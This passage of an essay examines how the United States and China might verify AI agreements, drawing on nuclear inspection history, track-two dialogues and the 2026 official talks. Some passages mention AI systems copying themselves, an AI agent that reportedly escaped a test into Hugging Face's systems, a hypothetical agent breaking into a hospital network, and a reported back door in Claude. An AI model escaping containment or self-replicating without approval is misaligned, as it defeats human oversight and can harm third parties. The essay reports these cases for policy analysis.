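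The programme collapsed within a year. American investigators suspected Chinese espionage at Los Alamos, and in May 1999 a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen information about advanced American warheads. Critics disputed much of the report, and nobody has shown publicly that the exchanges leaked a warhead design. That same month, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, and Beijing suspended arms-control talks. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, and the two countries opened a centre for it in Beijing in 2016.

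The subjects of the exchanges would have done fairly well on the four questions. But those questions cover only what a project itself might give away, and a spying scandal elsewhere in the same laboratory can end it. Joint work on AI verification might survive longer if it involved several institutions, some in third countries, so that one scandal or diplomatic crisis couldn't stop all of it.

### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

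An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. Radiation measurements can show this, but they can also reveal the warhead's design. Engineers have therefore worked for decades on information barriers, boxes that take a full measurement but show only a red or green light. The owner has to be sure the box doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure the green light is genuine.

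The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway began building a simple barrier together in 2007. The projects produced working prototypes, but inspectors have never used one under a treaty to confirm that a warhead is real. Inspectors under the New START treaty had a much easier task. They could use neutron detectors to check that an object was *not* nuclear, as its owner had declared.

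One obstacle is that the inspector can't take the box home afterwards, because its memory may contain secrets about the warhead. The two sides can reduce the risk of a rigged box by choosing boxes at random. Suppose the inspector's country builds ten identical boxes, and the warhead's owner randomly picks one to use and five others to take apart. If the inspector's country rigs one box, the owner has a one in ten chance of using it. Rigging more boxes raises that chance, but it also raises the chance that the owner finds a rigged one, and the second effect is larger. The inspector's country therefore has at best a one in ten chance of getting a rigged box used without being caught.

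This assumes that taking a box apart exposes any tampering, which is doubtful for a modern chip. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype warhead inspection device around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II. Its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. But the 6502 has only about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

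### Hidden flaws in joint tools

A state that helps build a verification tool could secretly add a weakness that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues call this a "verification backdoor". They suggest developing tools in the open and offering large rewards, known as bug bounties, to people who find faults.

Open development helps, but it can still let a back door through. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a free compression program used on many Linux computers, for more than two years and gained enough trust to publish new versions. The versions released in early 2024 contained a back door. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it that March only because he noticed that logging in to a computer was taking about half a second longer than usual. Part of the malicious code was in the published packages but not in the public source code, so reading the source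 code wouldn't have revealed all of it. Two states sharing software would also have to check that the program on their machines was built from the source code that everyone had examined.

Bug bounties attract independent researchers but are less likely to influence a government, because a flaw that could hide a forbidden training run might be worth far more to a state than any reward. Each state could instead pay its own team to attack the parts the other wrote, since that team would want to find the flaws.

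Test questions and perhaps some auditing tools have to stay secret, which also limits open development. The states could openly develop the software that runs a test while keeping the questions secret.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear explosion produces a shock wave that scientists can measure, and physics limits how well a state can hide it. Exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the seismic signal. In a 1966 American experiment in Mississippi, a cavity reduced the signal about 70-fold. But a bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity, so scientists can estimate how large a test a state could conceal. There is no comparable calculation of how much of a model's ability could stay hidden in an evaluation. Computing is more comparable to nuclear testing, because chips need power, give off heat and do a limited amount of work per second.

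The weapons laboratories also answered to governments, which could tell them to cooperate. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, and Shih and colleagues say that practical verification arrangements will require engaging both industry and public authorities. The American group behind the 1986 project was private too, but it had no valuable product to protect. A company that lent its engineers to a joint project would worry about competitors at home as well as the rival state.

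AI also changes much faster. The two sides took 16 years to agree on verification for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and the physics of explosions did not change in that time. Z.ai more than doubled its model's hacking score in about two months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with preparation, verifying AI development on large numbers of chips need not be harder than the problems nuclear arms control has already managed. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close the gaps quickly once governments want to. This is more realistic than perfecting a method first, since the models would change before the method was ready.

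For now, governments may prefer to work separately. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expresses doubt that Washington and Beijing can yet make binding agreements "with real teeth", and proposes that they pursue "AI safety in parallel". This approach avoids most of the risk of leaks and sabotage. It suits protocols and domestic safety rules, but is less suitable for verification tools, which both states have to trust.

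Two rival states could practise verification much more cheaply than the superpowers did in 1988, when each measurement required a nuclear explosion. Each state could host a sealed test of an open-weight model that both had already tested at home, with the other's equipment running alongside its own. An unexpected score would suggest a faulty method or attempted tampering. The states could repeat the exercise every few months with new models and equipment.

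## Track-two dialogues and official talks between the United States and China

Two rival states could test a model together only if both governments agreed, and people who understand the technology would have to supply the details. Those people can reach governments through track-two dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials. Official talks are called track one. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the subject at the research group GovAI, cites a count of 12 track-two dialogues on AI safety between China and the West.

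### How an idea reaches a government

Suppose an American researcher at a closed meeting proposes that both countries run the same sealed test on the same open-weight model. A Chinese participant who knows the ministries might reply that Beijing would never allow the test in a Chinese data centre but might accept one in Singapore. The group then writes down a version nobody objects to, and each side briefs its officials, who can use it, change it or ignore it.

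R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in one of these dialogues, describes their advantages in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Officials don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question. Outsiders can do that work, and governments keep "total deniability" over the results. Participants also carry ideas to their governments. The Americans are often former officials who may return to government, while Chinese academics such as Xue Lan advise their government without leaving their universities.

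Deniability makes the effect of these meetings hard to trace. A government that adopts an idea has little reason to credit a private meeting, and the participants have some reason to exaggerate their influence.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum's dialogues are the most technical of the three main series. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first. Each of the early meetings produced a short public statement that scientists from both countries signed.

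The Venice statement of September 2024 dealt with verification most directly. Its signatories wanted governments, companies and donors to pay for independent research on safety and on ways to verify claims without exposing secrets. At first, states would use these methods to check what their own developers reported about test results and safeguards. Later they might check each other, including on whether a state had declared its large training runs. The signatories suggested audits, software records and mechanisms in chips, and wanted international teams to develop these methods and try to break them.

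In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines specific enough to verify and for an international body to help standardise evaluations and verification methods. Both would give verifiers something to measure, but the group's statement didn't set any thresholds for passing.

Some of these ideas later appeared elsewhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, whose members include Bengio, grouped verification methods in much the same way in June 2025, as did Shih and colleagues in 2026. The dialogue's Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed that no AI system should copy itself without human approval. Nine months later, the Fudan University researchers called self-replication a red line when they reported that two open models could do it. These similarities suggest that the dialogue influenced researchers, although the ideas were already circulating in a small field. There is no comparable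 sign that either government adopted the Venice proposals on verification.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) run a dialogue on AI and national security. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Edelman and Ryan Hass, another former White House official, take part on the American side, and Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, on the Chinese side. Edelman says mutual interest has sustained the dialogue even though the two governments don't trust each other. Hass calls its progress jagged, because some rounds seem to achieve nothing while others move quickly.

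Its most tangible output is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The group published it in August 2024 and last updated it in January 2026. The glossary could help negotiators avoid the confusion over *anquan*, but governments don't have to use it. In September 2026, the two governments couldn't agree on what to call the subject of their talks.

Participants have also discussed the danger that terrorists or criminals might use AI for cyber attacks or biological weapons. When the two presidents agreed to hold AI talks in May 2026, the American account emphasised keeping advanced models away from such groups. The dialogue may have helped prepare officials to discuss the subject, but both sides had many other reasons to worry about it.

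### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a broader dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth meeting, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans, and Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led the Chinese. The participants also included Xiao Qian, the American technology analyst Paul Triolo and the head of China's semiconductor industry association. Nobody in the American delegation came from a leading AI developer, and the group recommended bringing in AI companies.

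The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) called for official talks on AI safety to concentrate on "interoperable evaluation and testing methods". The dialogue's participants thought this was more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. In practice, China and the United States might each keep their own tests but record the prompts, tools and number of attempts in the same way, so that each could understand the other's scores.

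The agreement doesn't mention verification, but one of its trade recommendations is similar. The participants suggested using technology to trace supply chains, in order to speed up customs checks on civilian goods such as chips and rare earths. Three months earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in its chips. Chinese experts were apparently willing to consider tracing when it would make trade easier, though following a shipment is much less intrusive than having a chip report its location for years.

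A year later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which is close to what the committee's dialogue had recommended. However, the more obvious push for official talks came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which found previously unknown software flaws in April 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the model's announcement the turning point.

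### The joint paper on verification

The paper by Shih and colleagues appeared on 24 November 2026, five days after the two presidents met in Shenzhen. Its 12 authors include Wang Dong of Peking University, the Shanghai cyber-policy scholar Lu Chuanying and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. Another author, Saad Siddiqui, had also worked on the comparison of research areas that rivals can share. The Safe AI Forum published the paper but didn't explain in its announcement who wrote which parts, how the authors settled disagreements or whether either government saw a draft.

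The authors present the paper as support for dialogue, so it is best read as an expert proposal rather than an early draft of a treaty. They also discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust, which is the part officials would have to approve.

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The first official US-China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts led by the White House official Tarun Chhabra and the State Department's Seth Center, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. The Biden administration never held a second round.

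Hass puts more of the blame on poor preparation. He calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived expecting different agendas and outcomes. Both explanations come from Americans, and Chinese officials might well say that trade was part of the problem. They used the meeting to object to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which Washington regarded as a separate matter.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy conditional on the other's, so the statement didn't need verification.

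### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping powerful models from non-state groups. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

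The talks took about four months to start. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would be the first on AI under Trump. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of wider consultations on the economy and trade. This gave AI the attention of senior officials, but it also put safety alongside the disputes over tariffs and chips that had distracted the delegations in Geneva.

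### The September agreement

After Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both versions, the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

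"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text did not use it. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than people, so a treaty that used the American term without defining it might seem to exempt every existing model.

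The incident channel is also undefined. Lim and Kok describe the proposal as covering AI incidents that threaten national security, but Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The leaders also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But a channel may not help in a crisis. Kimmel recalls that when an American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on an existing military line during the 2023 balloon incident, the Chinese military didn't connect the call.

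Even if Beijing answers, it may not believe Washington's explanation. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and Washington says the agent escaped from a test. The American company's own records would prove little, since the company could have invented them afterwards. Fingerprints of the data centre's traffic, recorded by both sides at the time, would be much harder to fake. Verification tools could therefore make the channel more useful even without a limit on what either side may build, but neither government's announcement mentions such tools.

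### Testing, verification and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what Washington wanted. He said the coming Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, Reuters reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected an exchange of best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping humans in command of the technology.

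That falls well short of an agreement to test each other's models. The September announcements mention only risks, benefits and incidents, and Bessent was describing what he expected to discuss. Neither he nor the announcements mentioned inspections, access to models, limits on training or ways to check the other side's claims. Officials may still have discussed verification in private.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent didn't say how this could be checked, and doing so would be very hard. A signed report from a chip can identify the model that recommended an attack, but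 it can't show whether an officer considered the recommendation or approved it within a second.

It isn't clear whether the promised November exchange took place. By early December, neither government had publicly confirmed a separate session of the AI dialogue. They might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had linked that meeting to the dialogue. If so, there is no sign yet of the regular technical meetings that an exchange on testing would need. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

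### Improving safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) sets out the "in parallel" approach, in which each country improves its own safety in its own interest, whatever the other does. The countries would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for them. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. China could also explain how it registers and tests models before public release, steps the United States has little experience of requiring.

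Sheehan doesn't expect Americans to believe Chinese promises. But if Chinese officials can explain in detail how they test for a danger, they have probably taken it seriously, and Washington can consider that when judging what they are likely to do. Without such exchanges, leaders on both sides may assume the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly, without bargaining. They would keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open models off the agenda. The former official Chris McGuire wants more from the dialogue, including agreements that would limit Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of governments that don't yet have a minimum of trust in each other.

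Kimmel's small survey supports setting modest goals for official talks. Seven former US officials and six people from track-two or AI safety work rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance of progress in official talks. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The others were more optimistic about almost every topic. Kimmel recruited people through personal contacts and referrals, and in a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 moves the average by more than 0.4. Even so, the gap between the former officials, who have negotiated with Beijing, and the others, who hope to see a deal, is worth taking seriously.

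Acting in parallel works poorly for safety measures that are worthwhile only if the rival takes them too. In a hypothetical case, delaying a dangerous model by six months gives a state 3 units of benefit from a safer launch and costs it 2 in lost sales. If its rival doesn't delay, the state also loses 4 by falling behind, for a total of 3 − 2 − 4 = −3. If both delay, each gains another 3 because the rival's model is also safer, for a total of 3 − 2 + 3 = 4. But a state that cheats while its rival delays gets 3 from the rival's caution and 4 from its lead, for a total of 7.

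Parallel action works for measures without that penalty, such as fixing a flaw that lets strangers take control of a company's AI agents, but not for the delay, since neither state would delay alone and each would be tempted to break a joint promise to delay. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September meeting that AI control needs time most of all, and that the two countries could help create it. Exchanging testing methods would not create that time. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach may not be enough and says governments would then have to adapt quickly. That would be difficult if nobody had built the tools to check a stricter agreement.

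### Building the tools before the agreement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for such an agreement. According to IFP, more than 1,300 people called for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They worried that if AI systems did the work of improving AI, progress might become too fast for governments to follow. They asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

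IFP recommends using the official dialogue with China to write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. It also wants other countries with national AI institutes to help. The reasoning is that a government won't seriously consider a limit it can't check. Harack and colleagues similarly say that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on how well states can verify it.

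Amodo, which builds verification hardware, gives examples of claims that verification tools could check. A state might claim that certain chips are running models but not training them, or that a training run uses only agreed code and data. Checking each claim requires somewhat different equipment, and Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. It would benefit from government funding, but it does need this guidance. If diplomats wait for finished tools while engineers wait for instructions, neither will make much progress. The official dialogue could help just by choosing one or two claims to work on.

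States could begin a treaty before verification tools are ready by switching data centres off until then, as David (in Somerville) suggests. The tools would make a treaty less burdensome, but they wouldn't be necessary for one. The shutdown would be enormously disruptive, however, because it would also stop permitted uses. States might accept that after a disaster, but they are much less likely to accept it as a precaution.

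Kimmel objects that Beijing may see proposals to declare computing power and pause training as a way to contain China while it is behind. China is already building up its nuclear forces towards parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position, and Kimmel thinks it may treat AI in the same way. Better verification tools wouldn't remove this political objection or give Beijing a reason to negotiate, though they would be ready if it changed its mind.

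### Trump's rejection of global rules

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The disagreement is partly about who should make rules. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) notes that the two countries disagree over the role of bodies such as the United Nations.

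There is a reasonable case for Trump's position. If American companies are ahead, an equal limit would hold them back more than their Chinese rivals, and the disadvantage would grow if China secretly broke it. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also thinks China is many years behind in making its own chips. Some American critics add that Beijing can use long negotiations to delay changes it doesn't want. They point to its record on earlier promises about trade and hacking.

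But a lead doesn't protect the United States from an accident at an American company or from a Chinese model that reaches the same ability later. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that one Chinese model was only eight months behind, so any protection the lead gives might not last long. A verified limit on both countries could keep the American lead while giving each more time to prepare, and it wouldn't require a global regulator. Trump has accepted a shared rule on military decisions, so his objection to international regulation doesn't seem to rule out every agreement with Xi.

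Failed promises are also a reason for better verification. In 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel notes that neither trusted the other to judge intent. A limit on the compute used in a training run would at least give inspectors something to measure.

### Chinese suspicion of American standards

Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, Asia Times reported. They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Dong's complaint about safety tests built around American companies' closed models is part of the same argument. If American experts write the tests, American companies may know what to expect, while Chinese companies may have to pay to catch up. A failed test could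 also become a reason to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets.

American conduct has given Beijing grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their systems, but it included no Chinese institution and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. The new US rule on chips in overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who value the talks partly for their insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that might decide to reveal as little as possible.

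Suspicion is mutual. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that China's national vulnerability database reported a back door in Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. But Xiao also writes that an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that had reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If that account is right, safety work on Chinese models can protect American companies too.

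Letting Chinese experts write half of the standards would best answer the charge that they favour American firms. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group on testing methods, incident reports and the release of new models that would meet online or in third countries. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left Americans to propose much of what the talks might cover.
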